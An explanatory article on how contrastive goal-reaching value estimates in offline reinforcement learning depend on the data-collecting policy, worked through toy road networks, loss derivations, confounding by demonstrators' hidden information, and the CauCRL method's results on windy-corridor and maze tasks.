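# How contrastive goal-reaching value estimates depend on the policy that collected the data

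## Goal-reaching, recorded behavior and a small example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, learn which actions to take. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a user names a situation, such as a robot arm holding a cup or a vehicle parked in a certain bay, and the agent has to bring it about. One family of methods can learn to do this from recordings alone. These methods train a neural network, the contrastive critic, to score which situations tend to follow which actions in the recorded runs, and the agent then picks the action that scores highest for the goal. But what tends to follow an action depends on what the people or programs in the recordings did next. An action that opens the best route to a goal can still score poorly because most of those who took it were heading somewhere else.

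A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is a choice available in that state. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π picks action a in state s.

Any state can serve as a goal, so a method can train on recorded states and actions without anyone writing rewards or labeling the data. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 85 datasets for testing goal-reaching methods, uses the entire state as the goal, not just a part of it such as the agent's position.

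In *offline* learning, the agent has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try anything out. A *trajectory* is a list of states and actions in the order they occurred. The policy that produced the records is the *behavior policy*, β. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that offline learning is harder than learning by trial because the learner does not know what would have followed the actions that nobody took, and cannot find out.

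Often several people or programs collected the data, each with their own policy. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) defines β(a | s) as the average of these policies, weighted by how likely a visit to state s is to have come from each collector. The weights change from state to state, so a collector may dominate β in states they visit very often but has no influence on it in states they never visit.

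### The future-state distribution

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, and follows some policy π from then on. Where will it be later? That depends on when one looks. The *future-state distribution* gets round this by looking at a random time, with nearer times more likely than distant ones. Let p₁(g) be the probability that the agent is in state g one step after s, p₂(g) the probability that it is there after two steps, and so on. Then

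p^π(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ p₁(g) + γ p₂(g) + γ² p₃(g) + … ]

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later times count for less, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. With γ = 0.9, the next state gets a weight of 0.1, the one after that 0.09, and the third 0.081.

A sample from this distribution is the state T steps after s and a in the trajectory that contains them, where T is drawn from a geometric distribution: T = 1 with probability 1 − γ, T = 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) gives an equivalent description, in which each episode stops at a random, geometrically distributed step and the distribution is over the states where episodes stop. The average offset is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Some draws fall past the end of records that stop early, but at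 γ = 0.9 a record that continues for 50 steps covers more than 99% of draws.

The *value* of an action for a goal is just this probability: Q^π(s, a) for goal g equals p^π(g | s, a). Elsewhere in reinforcement learning a value is a discounted sum of expected future rewards, and with a suitable reward the two notions coincide. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward at each step to 1 − γ times the probability that the next state is the goal. Discount those rewards, add them up, and the formula above comes back term by term. (Where states vary continuously, the chance of hitting a goal exactly is zero, and probability densities take the place of probabilities.)

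An action's value depends on which policy is followed afterward. The *behavior value*, Q^β, is the probability of being at the goal if the behavior policy is followed. The *optimal value*, Q*, is the same probability if the best policy for reaching that goal is followed. Q* can never be lower than Q^β, but the two can differ widely and even rank actions differently.

Papers differ in which state they count first. The formula above starts with the next state and gives the current state no weight. Lawson and colleagues also start there, as do *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) and the worked numbers below. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang,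 2026) start with the current state. This discounts every later state by one more step, which multiplies the value for any goal other than the current state by γ. When γ = 0.9, a value of 0.90 becomes 0.81. Lawson and colleagues also omit the factor 1 − γ, which makes their values ten times larger at the same γ. Neither choice changes how actions rank, because each multiplies the values of all actions by the same amount, but values from different papers may not be comparable.

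Being at the goal at a random time is only one definition of reaching it. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) compare it with two others, being at the goal at one exact step and getting there at any point within a window of time. They prove that the three definitions can require different policies in the same environment. In their example, an agent can cross a river by jumping, which seldom succeeds, or by taking a bridge, which takes longer. Whether it should jump depends on how the task rewards speed against reliability. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, the shortest path is best under both the random-time and window definitions.

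If the agent also stays at the goal once it arrives, the value of arriving after T steps is γ^(T − 1). At γ = 0.9, the value is 1 for arriving in one step, 0.9 for two steps and 0.81 for three.

### How a value comes out of the recordings

A *Monte Carlo estimate* uses whole recorded futures. We take all the records in which someone chose action a in state s, draw a random later time for each, and count how often the goal occurs at that time. The estimate doesn't use the critic's predictions, so it can only reflect recorded continuations.

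A *temporal-difference (TD) estimate* uses one recorded step and, for everything after it, the critic's current prediction from the next state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the TD target is available at every step, whereas the Monte Carlo target requires the complete episode.

*Contrastive training* turns the estimation into a classification task. The critic receives a state-action pair and another state, and must classify whether that state followed the pair in a record or was drawn at random from the data. To do this well, it must give high scores to states that follow the pair more often than they appear in the data overall, so its scores encode the future-state distribution.

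The sorting task works with either Monte Carlo or TD estimates. Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) used the Monte Carlo approach, taking their real pairs from recorded future states, while Zheng and colleagues built a TD version.

### Two roads from A to G

A network of six places is enough to show that the behavior value and the optimal value can differ. From A, the action "short" leads to B and the action "long" leads to C. C leads to E, and E leads to the goal, G. From B, "finish" leads to G and "turn off" leads to D. Both G and D are absorbing, so whoever arrives there stays. Every action works every time, and γ is 0.9.

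The recorded travelers all start at A and split evenly between the two roads. Out of a hundred, fifty go through C and E to G, ten go through B to G, and forty go through B to D. At B, travelers bound for D always turn off, and travelers bound for G always continue to G. The records contain their moves but not their intended destinations. Averaging over the destinations of the travelers who reach B gives β(turn off | B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

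Take "long" first. It brings every traveler to G in three steps, so

Q^β(A, long) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

"Short" can bring a traveler to G in two steps, which would be worth 0.9, but only a fifth of the recorded travelers who took it went on to G:

Q^β(A, short) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Sampling gives the same figure. When the traveler takes "short" from A, the sampled time offset is one step with probability 0.1, which puts the traveler at B. With probability 0.9 the offset is longer and the traveler has already settled, at G in a fifth of those cases and at D in the rest. The future-state distribution of "short" therefore puts 0.10 on B, 0.18 on G and 0.72 on D. In contrastive training, D appears as the positive example for this state-action pair four times as often as G.

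The TD calculation also gives the same result. From B, the behavior policy has an average value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for the goal G, and one step of discounting gives 0.18. The results agree partly because the network is simple, with everyone reaching B by the same road. Lawson and colleagues point out that when several policies collect the data, averaging their separate distributions over future states does not generally give the distribution for the averaged policy.

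The optimal values assume an agent that tries to reach G, in place of the travelers. This agent always goes on from B to G, so Q*(A, short) is 0.90. There are no decisions to make on the long road after A, so Q*(A, long) stays at 0.81.

| State | Action | Leads to | Share of travelers in that state | Behavior value for G | Optimal value for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | B | 50% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
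| A | long | C | 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B | finish | G | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | turn off | D | 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | go on | E | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E | go on | G | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two sets of values differ in only one row of the table, but that difference reverses the ranking at A. An agent that uses the behavior values to reach G therefore takes the long road, although the short one would get it there one step sooner.

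The figure of 0.18 exactly describes how the recorded travelers fared with respect to G after taking "short", and more data from travelers with the same habits would confirm it. Every traveler reached their intended destination without a wrong turn, and those who turned off at B took the direct road to D. But the figure is wrong for an agent that would do something else at B.

The share of travelers who take each road at A does not affect either value, because both are conditional on the action. If only one traveler in a hundred had taken the short road, its behavior value would still be 0.18, with fewer records to estimate it from. That value does depend on q, the share of travelers at B who go on to G. The behavior value of "short" is 0.9q, which exceeds 0.81 only when q is greater than 0.9. If 85% of the travelers at B went on to G, the long road would still have the higher behavior value.

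For a general discount factor γ, the condition is q > γ, which becomes stricter as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.99, more than 99% of travelers would have to finish. Arriving one step late reduces the value very little when γ is this high, so the short road's small advantage is outweighed if even a few travelers leave it for their own reasons.

When the goal is D, the same records give behavior values of 0.72 for "short" and 0 for "long", while the optimal values are 0.90 and 0. The value for "short" is still too low because some travelers at B went on to G, but the ranking is correct, so an agent that follows these values takes the right road.

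## What a contrastive critic estimates, and whose behavior it describes

The values 0.18 and 0.81 in the two-road example came from counting journeys. A contrastive critic doesn't count journeys, so any values must be derived from its scores. With one common training loss, the scores give the values up to a factor that doesn't affect the choice of action. With another loss, the scores also contain an arbitrary factor that can change which action looks best.

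### The best score under the binary loss

The critic assigns a *score*, f(s, a, g), to a state-action pair and a candidate future state g. Eysenbach and colleagues use one network to map the state and action to a vector and another to map g to a vector, then take the inner product of the two vectors as the score. The logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability that g is real, meaning that g followed the pair in a record.

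For each pair, training draws one real future state, with distribution p^β(g | s, a), and one *negative*, a random state with distribution p(g). It then adjusts the critic so that the average of

log σ(f) for the real state + log(1 − σ(f)) for the negative

becomes as large as possible. If the network is flexible enough to score every combination of s, a and g independently, each combination is a separate problem, and Huang and colleagues solve it in this way. Write P for p^β(g | s, a) and N for p(g). The state g turns up as the real one with probability P and as the negative with probability N, so it contributes

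P log σ(f) + N log(1 − σ(f)).

The slope of this expression in f is P(1 − σ(f)) − Nσ(f), which is zero when σ(f) = P/(P + N). The expression is concave, so this is its maximum. The odds σ/(1 − σ) then equal P/N, and the odds of a logistic function are e^f. The best score is therefore

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p^β(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

The pair's frequency in the data makes no difference because it multiplies both terms equally. But if the pair never occurs, neither term exists and the loss doesn't constrain the score, so an action that nobody took can end up with any score.

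In the example, suppose the data also contain journeys elsewhere and G makes up 30% of the negatives, so p(G) = 0.3. For "long", the ratio is 0.81/0.3 = 2.7 and the best score is log 2.7 = 0.99. For "short", the ratio is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 and the best score is log 0.6 = −0.51. An ideal critic assigns a 73% probability that G is real when it is paired with "long" and 38% when it is paired with "short".

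If G were half as common among the negatives, both ratios would double and both scores would rise by 0.69, so the gap between them would stay at 1.50. For any one goal, p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest behavior value.

The critic doesn't require separate estimates of p(g) or p^β(g | s, a), which would be hard to obtain when states are images. Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with a model that estimates the distribution of future states directly, using a simulated pushing task with goals defined by one to seven coordinates. The contrastive critic performed better when the goal had four or more coordinates.

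### The factor that the softmax loss leaves open

The second common loss, *InfoNCE*, trains the critic on a multiple-choice question instead of a yes-or-no one. Given a state-action pair, the critic assigns a score f to each state in a list of candidates. One candidate actually followed the pair, and the rest are random. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each candidate's e^f by the sum of e^f over the list, and training raises the probability of the real candidate.

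Bayes' rule gives the best possible probability that each candidate is the real one. If candidate i is real, the probability of the list is p^β(gᵢ | s, a) times p(gⱼ) for every other candidate j. Dividing by the product of p(g) over the whole list leaves p^β(gᵢ | s, a)/p(gᵢ), the same ratio as before. Candidate i's probability of being real is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for all candidates.

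The softmax reproduces these probabilities when e^f equals the ratio. It also does so when e^f equals the ratio times any number that all the candidates share, since that number cancels. The candidates share a state and an action, so the number can depend on both:

e^(f*(s, a, g)) = p^β(g | s, a) / [ p(g) × c(s, a) ],

where c(s, a) is any positive function. Choosing an action means comparing scores with different values of c. If c is 1 for "long" and 0.2 for "short", then e^f is 2.7 for "long" and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for "short", and the agent takes the short road. For an agent bound for G this happens to be the faster road, but only by luck, because c could just as well have been 5.

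Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that a loss of this kind recovers the right conditional distribution with any fixed number of random candidates, even one. To recover the scores themselves, they also have to assume that the scores for one input can't all be shifted by the same amount. A critic built from two vectors allows this shift if one coordinate of the goal's vector is constant.

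Methods that use this loss therefore need a way to control c. Zheng and colleagues show that the average of e^f* over random goals is 1/c(s, a), because p(g) cancels and the probabilities of all future states add up to one. When they train the policy, they divide e^f by an estimate of this average, which removes the factor of 1/c. Eysenbach and colleagues instead add a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the squared logarithm of the sum of e^f over a batch of goals. This pushes c toward the same value for every state-action pair, though only approximately, since a batch is a small sample. Even a light penalty can determine c, because the main loss doesn't depend on it. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this penalty in networks of up to 64 layers, because the softmax loss alone doesn't make the scores of different actions comparable.

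The multiple-choice question can also be reversed, so that the critic is given one future state and has to pick the state-action pair it followed from a list. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) sets out this "backward" loss alongside the forward one. By the same argument, the free factor must now be the same for every pair on the list, so it can depend only on the goal. *Efficient Real-world Testing of Causal Decision Making via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2022) proves the general result for use in planning experiments. A factor that depends only on the goal has no effect when an agent compares actions, just as p(g) has none.

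| Loss | e^f for the best score | Can the scores rank actions for one goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | p^β(g \| s, a) / p(g) | Yes |
| Softmax over goals | p^β(g \| s, a) / [p(g) × c(s, a)] | Only after a correction for c(s, a) |
| Softmax over state-action pairs | p^β(g \| s, a) × c(g) | Yes |

These results assume that the score can take any value. Some critics use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, so e^f stays between about 0.37 and 2.72. In the example, D never follows "long", so the ratio should be zero. Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, concludes that cosine scores are not guaranteed to rank actions by behavior value. Singh also points out that training compares goals for a given action, whereas an agent compares actions for a given goal. An ideal score gets both comparisons right, but trained networks can do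 well on the first and badly on the second.

### One critic for many commanded goals

In Eysenbach and colleagues' main experiments, the agent that collects the data has a goal to pursue in each episode (the command), and its policy depends on that command. The critic takes only a state, an action and a later state as input, not the command, so it pools everything that followed the same state and action under different commands.

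Lemma 4.1 of their paper states this precisely. The best critic satisfies e^f* = Q/p(g), where Q is the value of g under behavior averaged over all the commanded goals. The average weights each commanded goal by its probability given the state and action. The paper stresses that Q is not the value under the policy commanded to reach g.

In the two-road network, a traveler's destination corresponds to the command. The 0.18 for "short" is an average over two commands, with 0.90 for the fifth of travelers who have the command G and 0 for the rest. An agent that uses the critic to reach G will still have that command when it gets to B, so it needs the 0.90 figure.

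The value under the right command equals the optimal value here only because the travelers make no mistakes. If one in ten of those bound for G took a wrong turn at B and ended up at D, the value under the command G would be 0.81 and the average would be 0.16, while the optimal value would still be 0.90. Eysenbach and colleagues explain in a footnote that their earlier method, *C-Learning*, is meant to estimate the value under the right command.

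They call their method *on-policy* because it estimates values only for the policy that collected the data. It still reuses old data, storing up to a million steps and training on each one as many times as standard off-policy methods do. In online learning, β is therefore a blend of the agent's past versions under all their commands. Li and colleagues likewise define the policy in their analysis as whatever the stored trajectories contain. New data keep shifting this blend toward the agent's current behavior. Offline, no new data arrive, so the critic continues to estimate values for the original collectors.

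Eysenbach and colleagues also state that averaging over commands gives the same future-state distribution as a single averaged policy, which picks each action as often as the collectors did in that state. Lawson and colleagues' warning about averaging several policies applies here, as a third road into B shows. Suppose another fifty travelers reach B from a village, H, and all go on to G, so that sixty of the hundred travelers now passing through B continue to G. Taking "short" and then following the averaged policy at B would have a value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But the travelers from A behave as they did before, so a critic trained on whole recorded futures still estimates 0.18.

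Lawson and colleagues therefore say that the binary optimum gives the averaged policy's value only if that policy itself collected the data, in full-length runs. OGBench's version of contrastive learning, which uses the binary loss, trains on shorter trajectories from separate collectors. Strictly speaking, such a critic describes the collectors that took this action in this state, not all the collectors that pass through the states that follow. It also reflects any information those collectors had, so an agent without that information may not get the same results.

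### Value, travel time and appearance

The behavior value can differ from how easy the goal is to reach, how near it is in time, and how much it looks like the current state. These are three different properties, and a high score alone doesn't establish any of them.

As "short" showed, behavior value differs from how easy the goal is to reach. It is more closely related to travel time. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a special case in which the journey takes a fixed number of steps and the agent can stay at the goal, so value and travel time can each be calculated from the other. "Long" fits this case, and its value of 0.81 converts to three steps. The same conversion turns the 0.18 of "short" into about 17 steps, even though ten travelers arrived in two steps and forty never arrived.

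A method that learned travel times only from journeys that reached G would estimate two steps for "short" and three for "long", which is the right order. But it would still estimate two steps for "short" if only one traveler in a thousand could reach G that way, whatever actions they took, even though the optimal value would then be 0.0009.

An action with a shorter average travel time can have a lower value, even when the agent always reaches the goal. For example, one action might bring the agent to the goal in exactly 10 steps, while another takes 1 step half the time and 21 steps the other half, which averages 11. Neither action leaves any further choices, so behavior value and optimal value are equal. With γ = 0.9 and an agent that stays at the goal, the first action has a value of 0.39 and the second 0.56. The second has the higher value because, with discounting, arriving 9 steps earlier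 raises the value more than arriving 11 steps later lowers it.

The score can't serve as a distance either, even with its sign reversed. For a traveler who is at G and stays there, the value is 1, so with p(G) = 0.3 the negative of the score is −log(1/0.3) = −1.20. The distance from a place to itself should be zero. Myers and colleagues correct for this in their *successor distance*.

How much a state looks like the goal can be misleading about how far away the goal is. The third-floor corridor of a hotel may look exactly like the fifth-floor one, but if they are 40 steps apart, the value of getting from one to the other is below 0.02. Switching off the light changes almost every pixel of a camera image in a single step. If the goal is a dark room and the people in the recordings always switch the light straight back on and leave it on, the behavior value of switching it off is 0.10, even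 though the goal is one step away and the optimal value is 1.

Training a network on which states follow which makes its representations depend less on appearance alone. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a critic on images of a maze with nine rooms. A linear regression on the critic's state-action vectors predicted the length of the shortest path around the walls better than one on the features of a standard goal-reaching method. But appearance still affected the agents they trained. One agent that pushed objects across a white table succeeded in 78% of trials, but it failed every trial when they made the table yellow.

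### How the discount and the negatives change the score

In the two-road network, the score of "long" exceeds that of "short" by log(γ/0.2), where 0.2 is the share of travelers at B who go on to G. The gap is 1.50 at γ = 0.9, 0.92 at γ = 0.5, and negative when γ is below 0.2. The discount also determines how much passing through a place without staying counts. Every traveler who takes "short" is at B one step later, yet the value of B is 0.10 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

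Discounting causes a different problem when a run ends in failure, such as a robot falling over. Li and colleagues explain that contrastive methods usually draw the real future state from the steps before the failure and rescale the weights of those steps to add up to one. If L steps remain, their original weights add up to 1 − γ^L, so the rescaling multiplies each weight by 1/(1 − γ^L). At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 10 for a run that fails after 10 steps and 1.6 for one that fails after 100. A robot that lunges at the goal and then falls therefore gets far too much credit. Because the factor depends on the action, it can change how actions are ranked.

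Li and colleagues weight each training example by 1 − γ^L and add to the score a term for the predicted chance of surviving. They tested the correction on twelve simulated robot tasks. On nine, the robots spent much longer at the goal than with the uncorrected method, and on the other three they spent about as long or longer.

The choice of negatives sets p(g), and their number shifts the scores. Eysenbach and colleagues take their negatives from the training batch. Each pair's own future state is the real one, and the other pairs' future states are its negatives, so a batch of 256 gives every pair 255 negatives for one real state. In the derivation of the binary optimum, 255N then replaces N, which lowers every score by log 255, or 5.54. "Long" goes from 0.99 to −4.55 and "short" from −0.51 to −6.05. The ranking stays the same, but a score of zero no longer means the goal is as likely after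 the action as it is in general. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) recommends a batch size of 2,048 for learning from robot images, because the number of negative examples grows with the square of the batch size.

Because p(g) differs between goals, the goal with the higher score isn't always the more likely one. Suppose D makes up 20% of the negatives and B only 2%. After "short", the ratio is 0.72/0.2 = 3.6 for D and 0.10/0.02 = 5 for B. B scores higher, even though D is about seven times as likely, because B is much rarer among the negatives.

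Negatives don't have to be typical of the data. Huang and colleagues take theirs from failed demonstrations, and their proof holds for any source of negatives that doesn't depend on the state and action. If the source does depend on them, the denominator no longer drops out. Suppose the negatives came from the same journey as the pair, and G made up 80% of the negatives for "long" but 15% of those for "short". The ratios would be 0.81/0.8 = 1.01 and 0.18/0.15 = 1.2, so "short" would score higher despite its lower behavior value.

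## When demonstrators knew or intended something the data do not show

A behavior value measures how often the people who took an action went on to reach the goal, but an agent needs to know whether taking the action makes reaching the goal more likely. These differ when the demonstrators had an aim or information that the recordings leave out, because their actions then reveal that aim or information as well as affecting what happens next.

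### A wave at A

Suppose the ten travelers who take the short road to G all wave as they leave A, and the forty bound for D never wave. The action "short" is now two actions, one with a wave and one without. Waving doesn't affect the journey, so both lead to B.

A Monte Carlo critic learns from whole journeys. Everyone who waved was at G two steps later, so "short with a wave" has a value of 0.9 for G. Nobody who left without waving reached G, so "short without a wave" has a value of 0.

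A TD estimate for the averaged behavior policy uses one step of data and then its own estimate for B. The state "at B" doesn't include who waved, so the estimate for B pools all fifty travelers there. A fifth of them go on to G, so that estimate is 0.2, and both actions get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The Monte Carlo figures correctly describe two groups of travelers but are badly wrong about the effect of waving, while the TD figures correctly show that it has none. Yet an agent bound for G does better with the Monte Carlo figures. Since 0.9 is more than the 0.81 of the long road, it takes the short road, waves, and finishes at B, whereas with the TD figures it takes the long road. The Monte Carlo figures help because waving identifies the travelers who shared the agent's goal, and the agent can do at B what they did. The drawback is that the agent also copies whatever else those travelers had in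 common, so it would look for a dog to pat at A if they had all patted one there.

### When the averaged policy describes the data

As the third road into B showed, the averaged policy of Eysenbach and colleagues doesn't always produce the recorded futures. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024), which Eysenbach co-wrote, shows that over whole journeys from the start, the averaged policy visits every state exactly as often as the collectors did, but what follows a particular state can differ.

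In the counterexample, one collector always goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another always goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. No recorded trajectory contains both 2 and 4, however many the collectors produce. The averaged policy takes each exit from state 3 half the time, so half of its runs from state 2 end in state 4. At γ = 0.9, the value of state 4 from state 2 is 0 in the data and 0.45 under the averaged policy. The values differ because each collector follows the same route for the whole trajectory, while the averaged policy acts as if a new collector were drawn at every step.

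The averaged policy gives the right futures for an action if, at every later state and step, the travelers who took that action have the same mix of hidden goals as everyone recorded in that state. This is true when a single policy with no hidden goal collected all the data, when the state includes the goal, or when the collectors pick a new goal at random at each step. It was also true of the original two-road example, where everyone reached B by the same road. The condition fails for waving, because all the wavers at B go on to G, compared with a fifth of all travelers there. People rarely change their destination at every step, so the averaged policy is usually an approximation for human recordings.

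### The same records with a different explanation

The same recorded moves could have been made for a different reason. In this case, all fifty travelers on the short road want to reach G, but a gate between B and G is open on one day in five. The travelers hear on the radio each morning whether it is open. They wave and go through to G on the days it is open, and settle for D on the other days.

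An agent without a radio will find the gate open one day in five, whether or not it waves. For this agent, "short with a wave" is worth 0.18, and the long road is far better. The Monte Carlo critic still gives 0.9 because the records haven't changed, so the agent goes to a gate that is usually shut. The TD estimate of 0.18 is right only because the travelers finish exactly as often as the gate is open. It is also calculated as if "finish" always works, because it worked for everyone who tried it.

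Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the general argument with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model that learns from recordings of this expert, without seeing what the expert knew, concludes that opening a box always yields the prize. If the agent then picks box 1 at random, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same for box 2. The two probabilities at stake are

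P(prize | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The first number in each product is the probability of one arrangement of the boxes, and the second is the chance of a prize in that arrangement. In the top line, the expert's choice is evidence about the arrangement, so the prize is in box 1 with probability 1. The "do" in the bottom line marks an action chosen by someone who doesn't know what the expert knows. That choice is not evidence about the boxes, so each arrangement still has probability one half.

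Ortega and colleagues are mainly concerned with sequence models, such as language models, that treat their own earlier actions as evidence about the world, and they distinguish this from confounding in observational data. But a Monte Carlo critic estimates the probability of reaching a goal given that the demonstrator chose an action, while an agent that acts on the critic's scores needs the probability of reaching the goal if it takes that action itself.

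They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The imitated expert knew which machine was best and played it 60% of the time. In three sample runs of twenty rounds, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine twice. An imitator that treated them as interventions ended up on the best machine in all three.

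Richer observations can solve the problem. If the agent's camera showed whether the gate was open, the agent would have the information the travelers had and could safely do as they did. More recordings without that information don't solve the problem, even if they contain every possible sequence of actions and outcomes, because the hidden factor influenced all of them.

### The windy corridor

The gate is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that affects both the recorded action and its outcome. Huang and colleagues study confounding in contrastive learning on a grid with two routes. The short route takes about 13 steps and runs beside lava, while the safe route takes about 39. At each step the wind is still with probability 0.6, or blows from one of four directions with probability 0.1 each. On six squares of the short route, one of these winds pushes anyone who moves forward into the lava.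 The demonstrator feels the wind and waits whenever it is dangerous, but the learner has no information about the wind.

Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 952 follow the short route and 48 the safe one, and all of them reach the goal. In the recordings, moving forward beside the lava therefore never ends in the lava. The recordings show the *observational transition*, the distribution of next states after the demonstrator chose the action. The *interventional transition* is the distribution when someone takes the action regardless of the wind, and on an exposed square it gives a 10% chance of landing in the lava. At γ = 0.99, certain arrival has a value of about 0.89 on the 13-step short route and 0.68 on the 39-step safe route, so a critic trained on the recordings gives the short route the higher value. An agent that can't sense the wind survives the short route about half the time, so the route's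 true value for that agent is roughly 0.45.

TD training doesn't remove this bias. It can stop a hidden goal at A from influencing later steps, but here the recorded forward moves on the six exposed squares already give the wrong probabilities for the next state.

### What the recordings leave open

To separate what the data determine from what they don't, Huang and colleagues ask a counterfactual question: when the demonstrator chose action a′ in state s, where would action a have led? Write T(s, a, a′, s′) for the probability that the answer is s′. When a and a′ are the same, the recordings supply the answer. When they differ, nobody saw it. Averaging over what the demonstrator does gives the interventional transition:

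P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ over a′ of T(s, a, a′, s′) × β(a′ | s).

On an exposed square, the demonstrator moves forward 90% of the time, always safely, and waits 10% of the time. The chance that a forced forward move is safe is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x, where x is the unknown chance that moving forward would have been safe when the demonstrator waited. In the simulation, x is 0. If the demonstrator had waited at random instead, x would be 1, but the recordings would look the same. The value of moving forward is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that no method can work it out from these recordings alone.

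At B, where a fifth of the travelers finish, the corresponding sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × x. Here x is 1 if the others turned off because they wanted to go to D, and 0 if they turned off because the gate was shut. If only this step is uncertain, the value of "short" can be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.90.

Huang and colleagues propose using the lowest value that fits the data. They prove that this worst-case value never exceeds the true value, for any policy, state and action. The true T agrees with the recordings wherever a and a′ coincide, so it is one of the candidates, and the minimum over all candidates can't be higher than its value.

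The proof assumes that the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. This holds for the wind in the corridor, but not for a gate that stays open or shut for a whole journey. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the demonstrator almost never takes exactly the action in question, so the recordings alone put no limit on its outcome. The paper therefore also assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the state, the agent's action and the demonstrator's action. An action close to the recorded one must then have a similar outcome, and a pessimistic estimate can assume a worse outcome the further apart the two actions are.

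Without further restrictions, the worst case also penalizes actions for being rare. Half of the travelers at A took the long road, and nobody saw how the other half would have fared on it, so the lower bound for "long" falls from 0.81 to 0.405. In the corridor, fewer than one demonstration in twenty takes the safe route, so the same reasoning would put that route's value below 0.05 at the first choice and favor the lava. Huang and colleagues' corridor model avoids this with extra knowledge. It treats the results of turning as certain and lets an untested forward move end only near where the recorded moves ended.

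### Training on pessimistic rollouts

Their method, Causal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (CauCRL), approximates the worst case with neural networks. It first fits a model of what the demonstrator tends to do in each state, then a model of T. Training moves the second model's predictions toward the recorded next states when the agent's action matches the demonstrator's, and toward states from unsuccessful runs, such as the lava, when the actions differ. A limit on how sharply the network's output can change enforces the smoothness assumption.

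The method then simulates futures from a recorded state and action. At each step it draws an action the demonstrator might have taken, draws the next state from the model of T, and uses the agent's current policy to choose the next action. It redraws the demonstrator's action even at the first step, because keeping the recorded one would bring back the biased transition. States from these simulated futures replace those from the recorded futures as positive examples for the critic. The method then updates the policy to favor actions the critic scores highly while keeping it close to the recorded actions, and repeats the cycle.

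With an ideal critic, the scores give the value of the agent's own policy in the simulated world, up to the usual goal-dependent factor. CauCRL therefore no longer estimates the behavior policy's value. The lower bound still holds only if the learned T is the worst case, and training toward failure states only approximates the worst case.

Huang and colleagues compared CauCRL with standard contrastive learning and three other methods. GCBC imitates the recorded actions that led to each goal, GCIQL learns values by TD, and HIQL also picks intermediate states to aim for. The tests used the corridor and two mazes. In PointMaze, the short route crosses three patches of swamp that each trap the agent with probability 0.3. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot can walk through two rockfall zones or around them. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

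| Method | Windy corridor | PointMaze | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauCRL | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Standard contrastive learning | 51% | 35% | 63% |
| GCIQL | 51% | 35% | 62% |
| GCBC | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| HIQL | 51% | 18% | 41% |

In the corridor, CauCRL took the safe route in every test episode and failed only when it did not finish the route. In PointMaze, three of the baselines succeeded 35% of the time, which is almost exactly the chance that all three patches are inactive (0.7³ = 34%). These three never took the detour, although about a fifth of the recorded episodes ended in the swamp. GCIQL took the same shortcuts as the standard critic, which supports the point about TD training.

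The AntMaze result is weaker evidence for the theory. The simulation decides once per episode whether rocks will fall, which breaks the assumption of fresh noise at each step. One of GCIQL's five runs reached 91%, above CauCRL's best of 88%. CauCRL's transition model also trained on 300 extra episodes in which rocks hit the robot after the researchers overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait. The other methods did not train on these episodes, so part of the gain may come from better data. In the corridor, too, only CauCRL's transition model used the 1,000 runs of a random policy that supplied its failure states.

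### Futures cut off by failure

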